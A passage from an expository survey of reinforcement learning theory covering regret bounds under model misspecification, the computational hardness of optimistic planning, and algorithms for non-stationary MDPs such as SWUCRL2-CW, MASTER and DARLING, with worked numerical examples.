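The permanent term also appears without optimism. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies environments where a purely greedy agent can learn, because the unknown randomness comes from events its actions don't affect. Its regret bound still includes a term proportional to K times the approximation error, which the paper describes as unavoidable in general. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026)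 proves bounds with explicit misspecification terms for agents that pay a penalty for straying from a reference policy. It measures regret against the best policy under that penalty, and its theorem for multi-step episodes assumes valid confidence bounds rather than deriving them.

### Why more features amplify the error

Zanette and colleagues prove that some amplification is unavoidable. They use a measure called the inherent Bellman error. Take any linear value function for the next step, calculate the values one step earlier exactly, and find the nearest linear function to the result. The inherent Bellman error b is the largest distance that can remain. If no policy's total reward exceeds 1 and each step has d features, the worst-case regret of the best possible algorithm is of order

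$$dH\sqrt K+\sqrt d\,H\,b\,K$$

up to logarithms, once K is at least of order (dH)².

The factor of √d arises because a space with d dimensions has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. If each action's features point in a different one of these directions, weights that point in the same direction as one action predict a reward of 1 for that action and almost 0 for the rest. So if one hidden action has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the rewards are almost linear in the features, whichever action it is. But a failed try rules out only the action the agent took, as in the earlier example with many doors.

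Lattimore and colleagues turn this into a trade-off between accuracy and the number of tries. To be sure of finding an action within δ of the best, an agent may need at least

$$\frac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\zeta}{\delta}\Big)^2\right)$$

tries, even without noise. With 1,000 features and ζ = 0.001, getting within 0.002 of the best action can take 18 trillion tries. Getting within 0.092 takes at most about 7,700, however many actions there are. For the easier goal, the agent tries a well-spread selection of actions and fits the weights to their rewards, which magnifies the error by a factor of about √(2d) at most.

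In ordinary prediction, if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is about ζ² plus a term that vanishes with more data, and d does not multiply ζ². But a planner chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the predictions for those actions may be far less accurate than average.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) had already found this kind of hardness in MDPs in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Suppose a robot makes 50 left or right turns, and only one of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible endpoints has a reward. About 28,000 random features are enough to approximate every transition probability and the value of every policy to within 0.1. Yet even with a perfect map that lacks only the reward's location, the robot has to search about half the endpoints on average.

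For models, this result rests on a weak notion of closeness, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, because it limits the error in each transition probability separately. If there are 1,000 next states and each probability is off by 0.001, the total variation distance can be 0.5. When ζ limits the total variation distance instead, the bound of Jin and colleagues applies and the agent does not need exponentially many episodes. The permanent loss remains, and the bound is useful only if ζ is small compared with 1/(dH).

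### When a wrong model does little harm

If every suboptimal action earns much less reward than the best one, a small model error cannot make a suboptimal action look best for long. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds a threshold for linear bandits. Let Δ be the smallest loss from a suboptimal action. If the model error ζ is below about Δ/√d, some algorithm keeps its regret below a fixed limit with high probability, however long it runs. The paper also proves that above this threshold, regret can grow linearly while there are fewer rounds than actions.

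*Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the positive result to MDPs, provided ζ is below about Δ/(√d·H²). With ten features and ten steps, an error of 0.001 still allows constant regret if Δ is above about 0.32, ignoring constants and logarithms. This condition is demanding because an MDP often has some action only slightly worse than the best one.

The model can also be badly wrong in places that no policy is likely to reach. The bound of Jin and colleagues sets ζ to the largest error over all states and actions, while Li and Yang average the error over the states that each policy visits. Optimism may then fail in some states, but Li and Yang show that it still holds approximately on average over the states the best policy visits, which is enough for the proof.

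Their assumption also limits the average fourth power of the error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Suppose the model is completely wrong in one state, with an error of 1, and some policy reaches that state at a given step in one episode out of 10,000. The error and its fourth power both average 0.0001, so ζ has to be at least 0.1. That makes the bound useless with ten features and ten steps. Li and Yang chose the fourth power for convenience, so a different proof might be less sensitive to such states.

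A model's error can be harmless even if it is large and affects every action. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two options whose true rewards are 20 and 18. The agent's model predicts 3w for the first and w for the second, where w is a single fitted weight. Even the w with the smallest maximum error is off by 8.5 on both options, more than four times the difference between their rewards. But however the agent divides its tries, the fitted w lies between 6.7 and 18, so the model always ranks the first option higher and a greedy agent incurs no regret.

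If the options paid 18 and 20 instead, the same agent would still prefer the first one and lose 2 in every round. The best fit would be wrong by 10.5, not much more than before. The agent's loss here depends on whether the error changes which option looks best.

Banerjee and Gopalan give a general test for a bandit with d features. Any d options with linearly independent features determine a set of weights that reproduces their true rewards exactly. If every such set of weights ranks the best option first, regret is of order √T both for unmodified LinUCB and for an agent that chooses at random with a probability that falls like 1/√t. They also give a condition for MDPs under which fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns values, finds a nearly optimal policy despite large errors. The bandit test requires the true rewards, so it can help explain why a crude model worked but can't show in advance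 that one will work.

### Learning without knowing ζ

Designers must know ζ to widen the agent's error bars correctly, and they rarely do. As with any error bar, setting the value too low risks lock-in, and setting it too high makes the agent test bad options for longer.

Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the choice by working through levels of increasing precision. In a one-step problem, their algorithm tests actions at level l until the uncertainty is below 2^(−l). It then discards those that look worse than the best by about that much and passes the rest to the next level. Ignoring the number of features, level l takes about 4^l tests, but the expected rewards of the actions being tested differ by at most about 2·2^(−l). The million or so tests at level 10 therefore lose at most about 2,000 in total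 reward. Once 2^(−l) is smaller than the model's error, the estimates are no longer reliable, but the remaining actions are all nearly equally good.

When extended to MDPs, the method lowers the permanent term to √d·H²Kζ, up to logarithms. In the example with ten features and ten steps, the loss per episode falls from about 1 to 0.32. A designer can also set an error tolerance so that the memory and computing time per episode stop growing with K. The bound then uses the larger of ζ and the tolerance in place of ζ.

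Li and Yang offer a wrapper that runs an existing algorithm with an assumed ζ of 1, then 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each run lasts 1/ζ² episodes, so the run for ζ = 1/1,024 takes about a million. The wrapper compares the average rewards of successive runs. A large change suggests that the assumed value has fallen below the true one, so the agent returns to the policies from the run before the change. The wrapper keeps the order of the original regret bound if every episode starts in the same state.

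### Competing with the best policy in a class

If no model is right, a designer can instead aim for a policy nearly as good as the best one in a given class, even if better policies exist outside it. This goal is called agnostic learning. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that any class of models yields a class of policies of the same size, since each model has a best policy, but the reverse does not hold.

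In the parcel example, the linear models yield only two policies for large orders, accept and refuse. A robot that tried both and compared the actual rewards would soon learn to accept, even if the weights fit badly. But direct comparison takes many attempts when the class is large. In the example with 50 turns, if each policy is a fixed sequence of lefts and rights, the class contains the best policy. Each attempt rules out only one sequence, though, so the robot again needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ attempts on average.

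Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that agnostic learning can still require an infeasible number of samples, even when the agent can return to any state it has already seen and the class contains the best policy. Learning becomes feasible in Block MDPs, where each observation comes from exactly one hidden state, if the agent also has a second way of resetting the environment.

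Another approach is to restrict the policy class. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the class is convex, so that any mixture of two policies in it is also in it. They also assume, roughly, that any policy much worse than the best in the class can be improved by a small change within the class. Under these assumptions, they bound the number of samples that three methods that improve a policy gradually need to find one that performs nearly as well as the best in the class, but they don't bound regret.

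## Can the optimistic plan be computed?

Many regret theorems count only the agent's interactions with the environment. They assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the best policy under the most favourable model in the confidence set, however long the computation takes. UCRL-VTR, GP-UCRL and LC³ rely on one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises readers to assess the computation required separately.

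An optimistic agent has to search over models as well as fit them, and fitting alone can take a lot of computation. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), linear models need only ridge regression, which is quick. Kernel methods can take on the order of n³ operations for n data points, so ten times as much data can take about a thousand times as long. Neural networks need gradient descent, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

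### Why separate error bars make planning easy

UCRL2 gives each state-action pair its own error bar, so the planner can choose the most favourable model for each pair independently. Such a confidence set is called rectangular, and it lets the planner treat the choice of model as part of the action. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward and transition probability within the error bars as a fictitious action. This gives a single larger MDP that value iteration can solve.

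With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies and infinitely many models, but each round of value iteration requires only 100 separate choices. Boone and Zhang give a total computing time of order DS³AT for their algorithm when it uses UCRL2's confidence set. For ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, that is about 200,000 operations per step, ignoring constants.

### What shared parameters change

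Suppose a robot has to pass two doors in a row to earn a reward of 1. The first door is open with probability w and the second, independently, with probability 1 − w, and the robot knows nothing about w. If each door has its own error bar from 0 to 1, the planner assumes that both doors are always open and values the route at 1. But no value of w makes both doors always open, and the route is worth at most 0.25, when w is 0.5. If the robot also knows a route worth 0.5, it has no reason to try the doors.

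Value iteration can't find the 0.25. It works backwards, so it starts with the second door and sets w to 0, which keeps that door open. If it keeps w at 0, the first door never opens and the route has a value of 0. If it chooses w again for the first door, it gets a value of 1, which isn't possible under any model in the class. The best w for the route isn't the best for either door alone, so the planner has to consider both doors together.

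With one unknown number, the planner can try many values. Suppose instead that there are 50 hidden switches, each on or off, and many doors. Each door depends on three switches and opens if at least one of them is in the right position for that door. The robot knows these rules but not the positions of the switches. The route's optimistic value is 1 if some setting of the switches opens every door, and 0 otherwise. Trying every setting would take about 10¹⁵ checks. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

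But the robot could walk the route once and see whether the doors open. If they don't, it loses 0.5 compared with the known route. So the optimistic plan can be hard to compute even when the environment is easy to learn.

The optimistic method that Dani and colleagues analysed in 2008 for linear bandits has a similar difficulty, even without states. Suppose an agent sets 40 dials between −1 and 1, and the average reward is a weighted sum of the settings. If it knew the weights, it would turn each dial fully in the direction of its weight. An optimistic agent instead maximizes

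$$x^{\top}\hat w+\beta\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x}$$

where x lists the settings, ŵ is the estimate of the weights and V summarizes the past settings. The square root contains products of pairs of dials, so the best position for one dial depends on the others. Some combination of extreme positions is always best, but there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, of them. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general.

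The planner can avoid this search by using a larger confidence set with flat sides and only 2d corners, where d is the number of weights. With d = 40, the most favourable weights lie at one of 80 corners, and for each corner the planner can set every dial separately. The larger set extends up to √d times as far, so the regret bound grows by a factor of about 6.3.

### Problems that are hard for every algorithm

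In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) study MDPs with two actions, deterministic transitions and random rewards, where the values of the best policy are linear in d known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy. But no randomized algorithm can find one in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

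The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle with at most one solution into an environment. In terms of the doors, each state is a setting of all the switches. The environment shows the agent a door that this setting leaves shut, and the agent must flip one of that door's three switches. At least one of the flips brings the setting closer to the solution, but the agent doesn't know which. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. If the agent runs out of steps first, its chance of a reward is so small that, in polynomial time, it will almost certainly receive only zeros. An agent that reliably finds a good policy has therefore solved the puzzle.

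The hardness depends on the rewards being random. If they were deterministic, an agent could solve this type of problem in time of order dH, according to a follow-up paper by Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023). *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* makes a stronger assumption, the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which holds that even randomized algorithms need time exponential in the number of variables to solve 3-SAT. Under this assumption, problems with three actions need time at least exponential in the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Known algorithms take time exponential in the smaller of d and √H. If d and H are both 10,000, these exponentials are about 22,000 and 10⁴³, so the time actually needed is still very uncertain.

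Requiring more policies to have linear values doesn't necessarily make a near-optimal policy easy to find. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) assumes linear values for every policy in a chosen class, and proves that for one such class, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. Assuming the randomized exponential time hypothesis, it proves a similar result for softmax policies, which choose higher-scoring actions more often.

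Training a neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet it often works in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, therefore ask whether exploration would still be hard if prediction were easy. They study Block MDPs, in which the agent has to decode hidden states from observations such as camera images. The number of episodes the agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoding rules, but without further assumptions, the computing time of known algorithms grows with the number of rules itself.

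They construct families of Block MDPs in which exploring without a reward takes more computing time than predicting a number from the observations. The ratio of the two times can exceed any chosen power of HAS·ln N, where N is the number of decoding rules. The proof assumes that noisy parities are hard to learn, a standard type of assumption in cryptography. In the earlier example of a lamp that shows whether an even or odd number of certain switches are on, the proof requires the time needed to identify those switches to grow faster than any power of 1/δ when the lamp is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ.

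Golowich and colleagues also show, under a cryptographic assumption, that a perfect prediction subroutine would not be enough for efficient learning in Block MDPs when there is a reward. They point out that almost every new algorithm for these environments assumes a different set of oracles, some of which may be much harder to build than others. Their own comparison is also limited, because prediction in their construction is easy only for data that some policy in the family could have produced.

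### From REGAL to a practical algorithm

Even in a finite MDP, prior knowledge can make the error bars depend on one another. Suppose a robot earns 0.99 per step in one room and 1 per step in another. The door from the first room to the second opens on one try in a hundred. The robot can't go back, so the diameter is infinite and UCRL2 has no guarantee. But a robot that starts in the worse room earns 0.01 less per step for about 100 steps, so the bias span is only 1.

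Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, a paper first published in 2009, use the span in place of the diameter. Their algorithm chooses the model M in the confidence set that maximizes

$$\rho^*(M)-C\cdot\text{span}(M)$$

where ρ* is the best average reward under that model. The regret is of order span·S√(AT). But the right value of C depends on how often the agent will visit each state and action in the coming episode, which it can't know in advance.

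A variant, REGAL.C, needs only an upper limit c on the span and considers only models whose span is at most c. Bartlett and Tewari give no practical way to do this search. The span depends on differences between the values of states, so a favourable transition in one state may be allowed only if transitions elsewhere are less favourable. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues suspect that the problem may not have a well-defined maximum. Another variant, REGAL.D, was meant to work without knowing the span, but Fruit and colleagues report a major flaw in its proof in their paper on TUCRL.

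Fruit and colleagues make REGAL.C practical with the SCAL algorithm, which keeps every model in the confidence set and limits the span of the policy instead. This search includes every relevant choice that REGAL.C allowed, so the best value it finds can't be lower and the plan stays optimistic. After each round of value iteration, SCAL caps all values at c above the lowest. With c = 5, values of 0, 3 and 12 become 0, 3 and 5. The regret is of order c√(ΓSAT), where Γ is again the largest number of next states an action can lead to.

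The agent still has to know a valid limit. In an example from the paper, staying in one state earns 0.5 per step and staying in another earns 1, while moving between them earns nothing. The best policy earns 1 per step and has a span of 1. If the limit c is 0.8, the best permitted policy leaves the better state one time in nine and earns 0.8 per step. An agent with this limit would lose at least 0.2 per step on average, however much data it had.

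EBF then reached the optimal regret rate in 2019, but it again relied on an oracle and on knowing the span. Boone and Zhang's algorithm, PMEVI-DT, needs neither. It estimates from data how much the values of different states can differ, and adjusts the values to fit these estimates after each round of value iteration. It also replaces the optimistic expected value of the next state with

$$\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')u(s'),\;\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')u(s')+\beta\Big\}$$

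where β is an error bar for that one expected value. In the earlier example with three next states, UCRL2's planner raised the expected value from 6.8 to 8.6. If β is 0.5, PMEVI-DT stops at 7.3. The planner still chooses the transitions for each state separately, and the adjustment between rounds deals with the links between states.

The table uses a span of 10, six states and two actions. The last column gives the number of steps after which each bound reaches the optimal rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

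| Algorithm | Regret rate | Practical to compute | Must know the span | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C | span·S√(AT) | no | yes | never reaches it |
| SCAL | span·√(ΓSAT) | yes | yes | never reaches it |
| EBF | √(span·SAT) | no | yes | 2 × 10¹³ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span·SAT) | yes | no | 10⁴⁷ |
| FOCUS | √(span·SAT) | yes | no | 43,000 |

PMEVI-DT made the plan computable, but its guarantee takes far longer than EBF's to reach the optimal rate. FOCUS, the bonus-based algorithm by Zamir and colleagues, removes most of this delay.

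### Bonuses and other ways to avoid the search

The three-state example shows why a bonus can replace the search. UCRL2's planner moved a probability of 0.18 from a state worth 0 to one worth 10. It could have kept the observed frequencies and added 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 to the expected value, which also gives 8.6. According to Curi and colleagues, Neu and Pike-Burke proved in 2020 that optimistic planning and exploration bonuses are equivalent in finite and linear MDPs. With a bonus, the agent plans for only one model. Posterior sampling has the same advantage if the agent can draw a model from its posterior.

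Bonuses also combine well with other methods. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) uses them with SCAL's truncated value iteration, for both finite and continuous MDPs. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) uses a bonus to cancel an estimation error that depends on which policy the agent is compared with. The bonus adds a smaller term to the regret, which is the same for every comparison policy.

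Adding a bonus can break linear Bellman completeness, the assumption that makes learning possible. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, consider environments where, if the values at one step are linear in known features, the values calculated for the previous step are linear too. With a single feature φ, a bonus might turn the value 2φ into 2φ + 0.1φ². This is harmless in a linear MDP, because the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the current features. Here only linear functions are guaranteed to have that property, so the values calculated for the previous step may no longer be linear, and a linear function may not fit them.

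Searching over all plausible value functions avoids the bonus but requires solving a complex non-convex problem. Mhammedi and colleagues solve the case with deterministic transitions, random rewards and random starting states. Their algorithm builds, step by step, a small set of policies that together cover all the relevant combinations of features, then plans with their data. It finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, but the theorem doesn't bound its regret during learning. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the general case with random transitions as open.

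*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with a regret bound for problems with deterministic transitions. It assumes that every policy's values are linear. Kane and colleagues had shown that random rewards can make such problems intractable when only the best policy's values are linear.

In the simplest version, an action is covered if the data determine its value to within about ε. If every action in a state is covered, the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. Otherwise, it tries an uncovered one. After the episode, the agent finds the last uncovered action it took and records only the reward from that point on. Every later state was fully covered, and the agent no longer changes its policy in such states. Since the transitions are deterministic, repeating that action in the same state would lead along the same path, so the recorded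 reward remains valid even after the agent changes its policy elsewhere.

This removes the need to search over models or return to earlier states in a simulator. The full version has regret of order dH³√K, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, with ten features and ten steps, this bound falls below the trivial one after about a million episodes.

In 2020, Abeille and Lazaric proposed an algorithm for linear-quadratic control that Curi and colleagues describe as equivalent to H-UCRL, which plans with imagined controls. Abeille and Lazaric proved that a planner can solve the linear-quadratic problem efficiently by using a relaxation that penalizes plans for leaving the confidence set instead of forbidding them to leave it. H-UCRL has no comparable guarantee for general nonlinear systems.

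An agent can also plan less. In a 2019 refinement of UCRL by Efroni and colleagues, the agent starts with optimistic values everywhere and looks only one step ahead, updating the values of the states it visits. Outdated values are still too high, so the agent stays optimistic. For finite MDPs with fixed-length episodes, this gives the same regret rate as full planning. FOCUS instead repeats its updates until the values settle, which Zamir and colleagues consider essential for regret bounds that shrink when the environment is less random.

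### What an imperfect planner costs

Suppose that in episode k the planner's policy has an optimistic value within ξ_k of the highest possible. If the confidence set contains the true model, the best policy's true value V* can then exceed the optimistic value Ṽ of the chosen policy by at most ξ_k. Splitting the gap as before gives

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\tilde V_k-V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

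More data reduce the terms in the second sum but not the planning errors in the first. If ξ_k is always 0.1, planning can add 0.1 to the regret in every episode.

UCRL2 and SCAL avoid this by planning more precisely over time. For a plan made at step t, they allow an error of 1/√t in the average reward per step, and PMEVI-DT uses a precision setting of √(ln t / t). The table compares UCRL2's schedule with a fixed error of 0.01 per step.

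| Steps | Largest loss, fixed error | Largest loss, shrinking error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | about 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | about 76,000 |

Value iteration can reach any precision if it runs for long enough. A planner for neural networks may get stuck at a local optimum, and there is usually no way to measure how much better the best plan is. In the example with 50 switches, the planner might never find the one setting that opens every door. The robot would then keep taking the route worth 0.5 and get no data about the doors. If they are in fact open, it loses 0.5 per episode forever, just as if its confidence set had excluded the truth. If the planner instead finds the setting with probability 10% in each episode, it fails in only nine episodes on average before it first succeeds, and the robot loses an average of 4.5 in total.

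Overestimating the optimistic value is safer than underestimating it. The larger confidence set for the dials, SCAL's wider search and the outdated values in one-step planning can all make a plan look too good, but this only leads to extra exploration as long as the overestimate shrinks with data.

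## Do the guarantees hold if the environment changes?

All the regret bounds so far assume that the environment does not change while the agent learns. But a delivery robot's wheels wear down, and people block corridors and clear them again. The model class may then contain the right model at every moment, even though no single model fits all the data.

The agent is slow to detect when the option it is using gets worse. Suppose a robot's usual route is worth 0.8 for 100,000 runs and then drops to 0.2, while another route is always worth 0.5. The usual route's average value takes another 100,000 runs to fall to 0.5, and the robot keeps using that route for most of this time.

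An improvement in an option the agent rarely tries is harder to detect. In the earlier bandit example with options worth 0.5 and 0.2, an agent whose error bar widens with the logarithm of time tries the worse option about once every 46,000 steps around step one million. If that option's value rises to 0.8 just after a try, the agent loses about 13,800 in reward before its next try. Around step one billion, the tries are about 46 million steps apart.

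Low regret in a fixed environment makes it harder to adapt to change, because it requires the agent to stop testing bad options. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that if an algorithm's regret over T steps grows only like ln T in a fixed environment, its regret can be at least of order T/ln T in a changing one. For a million steps, T/ln T is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

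### Regret against a moving target

With a changing environment, comparing the agent with one fixed policy is too lenient. If two routes swap values of 0.2 and 0.8 every day, a robot that always takes the same one does as well as any fixed policy, but loses 0.3 per run on average against the better route of each day. Researchers therefore use dynamic regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho_t^{*}-r_t\big)$$

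Here ρ*ₜ is the best long-run average reward in the environment as it is at step t, and rₜ is the reward the agent receives.

The simplest remedy is to discard all the data from time to time. Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where ℓ is the number of periods in which the environment stays the same. If the diameter never exceeds D, then with probability at least 1 − δ the dynamic regret is at most

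$$65\,\ell^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,DS\sqrt{A\ln(T/\delta)}$$

The exponents come from balancing the loss in phases where the environment changes against the regret in the other phases. Suppose the agent knows T and restarts every (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps. With eight periods in a million steps, it restarts every 2,500 steps, which gives 400 phases. At most eight phases contain a change, and even if the agent earns nothing in them, it loses only 20,000. Each of the others has regret of order √2,500 = 50, which adds another 20,000. These figures leave out the constants and the factors for the size of the environment.

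With a single period, the same calculation gives 10,000 for each part, so the bound for eight periods is twice as large. Even if the environment never changes, the bound is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T, because the agent keeps discarding good data.

If changes come at a constant rate, the number of changes ℓ is proportional to T and the bound is linear in T. With one change every 100,000 steps, ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 0.02T, but the constants make the full bound much larger. For the six-state RiverSwim with δ = 0.05, the full bound is below the trivial bound T only if the periods between changes last more than about 10¹⁴ steps on average.

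### Measuring the amount of change

Counting changes exaggerates the effect of slow wear. If a motor weakens slightly at every step, the number of changes equals the number of steps, and the restart bound is useless. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure the total variation over the run:

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{s,a}\big|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\big|+\max_{s,a}\big\|p_{t+1}(\cdot|s,a)-p_t(\cdot|s,a)\big\|_1\Big)$$

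One algorithm restarts UCRL2 in phases and widens every error bar by the amount of variation in the current phase. The set of plausible environments then contains every environment the agent meets during the phase, so optimism still holds. The regret is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·DS√A, up to logarithmic factors.

In a phase of n steps, random error adds about 1/√n to the regret per step, and drift adds about nV/T. The two are equal when n is (T/V)^(2/3). If a robot's rewards drift by a total of 0.5 over a million steps, the best phase length is about 16,000 steps and the regret is about 7,900, again ignoring the other factors.

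No algorithm can improve on the exponents of V and T. For fixed-length episodes, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) gives a lower bound of order (SAV)^(1/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3), and its algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is within a factor of H^(1/3) of that bound. Steady drift therefore causes a permanent loss, as Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* By the same calculation, a drift of one in a million per step that continues forever causes a loss of about 0.01 per step.

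The method of Ortner and colleagues requires the agent to know the variation in each phase, which a robot's owner could rarely supply.

### How ordinary optimism can fail

A sliding window uses only the most recent W steps of data. This works well in bandits, but *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) shows that it can mislead an agent that has to move between states.

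Their example amounts to two rooms joined by two doors, one open and one locked. The robot can always cross in one step through the open door. The locks swap every 1,000 steps. The robot tries the locked door for 1,000 steps, gets through when the locks swap, and then tries the door that has just been locked. The data therefore contain two crossings in 4,000 tries, and in the fitted model crossing takes about 1,000 steps.

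The error bars do not solve this problem, because they contain the average of the environments in the window but not necessarily any environment that existed. In this example, every model in the confidence set has a diameter of at least order √(W/ln W), although the true diameter was 1 throughout. The UCRL2 proof multiplies errors by the diameter, so it no longer gives a useful bound, though the agent's actual regret is not necessarily high.

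Cheung and colleagues widen the confidence set for every transition distribution by a constant η. If the widened set contains the current environment, the diameter of the optimistic model stays bounded. If it doesn't, the environment must have changed by at least about η within the window, and the total variation limits how often this can happen. With η = 0.14, the planner can move a probability of 0.07 to the other room, so crossing in the optimistic model takes at most about 14 steps on average.

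The regret of their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, is of order

$$D\,(V+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}$$

For six states, two actions, a million steps and a total variation of 1 in the transitions, the formulas for SWUCRL2-CW set the window to about 9,900 steps and η, the extra width added to the error bars on the transitions, to about 0.14. The algorithm adds this width because error bars as narrow as the data allow can be too narrow when the environment changes, unlike in a fixed environment. A second algorithm, BORL, runs SWUCRL2-CW in blocks and learns from the rewards which window and η to use. It reaches the same regret rate without knowing the amount of variation, V.

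Even in bandits, a short window discards the data that led the agent to reject an option, so the agent tests it again, while a long window delays its response to a change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves a lower bound that holds for the standard sliding-window algorithm at every window size.

### Detecting a change

An agent that could detect changes in its environment would need to discard data only after a change. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes MASTER, a method that adds change detection to an existing optimistic algorithm.

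MASTER runs several copies of the algorithm, each scheduled for a different length of time, and uses the copy with the shortest schedule to choose actions. A new copy starts without old data, so it can detect that a previously rejected option has improved. In a block of about a million steps, MASTER starts around 32 copies that last 1,024 steps each. Each of these copies has regret of order √1,024 = 32, so their combined regret is about 1,000, the same order as the regret of one uninterrupted run over the whole block.

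Two tests trigger a restart. The first checks whether a copy has earned much more than the lowest optimistic value so far, which suggests some option has improved. The second checks whether rewards have fallen well below the optimistic values, which suggests the environment has worsened.

The table compares the stated rates over a million steps split into eight periods, with a variation of 0.5 at each of the seven changes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment.

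| Method | Rate | Example | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with restarts | ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 20,000 | ℓ |
| Ortner and colleagues | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 15,200 | variation in each phase |
| SWUCRL2-CW | (V+1)^(1/4)T^(3/4) | 46,000 | V |
| BORL | (V+1)^(1/4)T^(3/4) | 46,000 | nothing about the changes |
| MASTER | the smaller of √(ℓT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T | 2,800 | D, if there are no resets |

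MASTER has by far the best rate, but its two tests may never trigger in practice. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that neither test can trigger in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. Both tests compare differences between rewards, which are at most 1, with thresholds that shrink as the run gets longer. For a million steps, the lowest possible thresholds are about 16 and 5. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for a two-option bandit, detection requires at least 143 billion steps. MASTER's regret bound stays above the trivial bound until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

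On shorter runs, MASTER therefore amounts to restarting at random. In simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, methods that detect changes with standard statistical tests consistently outperformed MASTER.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report an error in the lemma on which MASTER's regret analysis rests. MASTER decides by independent random draws when to start each copy. The lemma conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of these draws, but then uses the original probabilities. They add that the calculation would be wrong even without the conditioning, and that they know of no way to repair it. MASTER's rate is unproved unless someone finds a repair.

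The paper that introduces the DARLING algorithm proves the first lower bound on regret for episodic MDPs with abrupt changes, which is of order √(ℓSAH³K) over K episodes. DARLING's regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors under two further assumptions. The algorithm occasionally takes random actions for an episode and uses the data from these episodes only to test whether any reward or transition probability has changed. When it detects a change, it restarts the learner.

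The guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability. That probability is tiny in a long chain where only steady movement to the right reaches the end. The guarantee also assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to collect enough data. With six states, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, the theorem's schedule starts with about one test episode in every 35,000, so the guarantee is only useful for much longer runs.

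In experiments, DARLING earned more reward than every competing method, including MASTER, on all ten benchmarks with abrupt changes, even though nearly all the runs violated the theorem's assumptions. The runs lasted 50,000 episodes and averaged up to 659 changes.

Restarts can also be less drastic. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) criticise RestartQ-UCB for discarding everything it has learned and for restarting on a fixed schedule even when its policy still works. Their partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced dynamic regret by up to 91% in experiments.

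### The cost of computing a new plan

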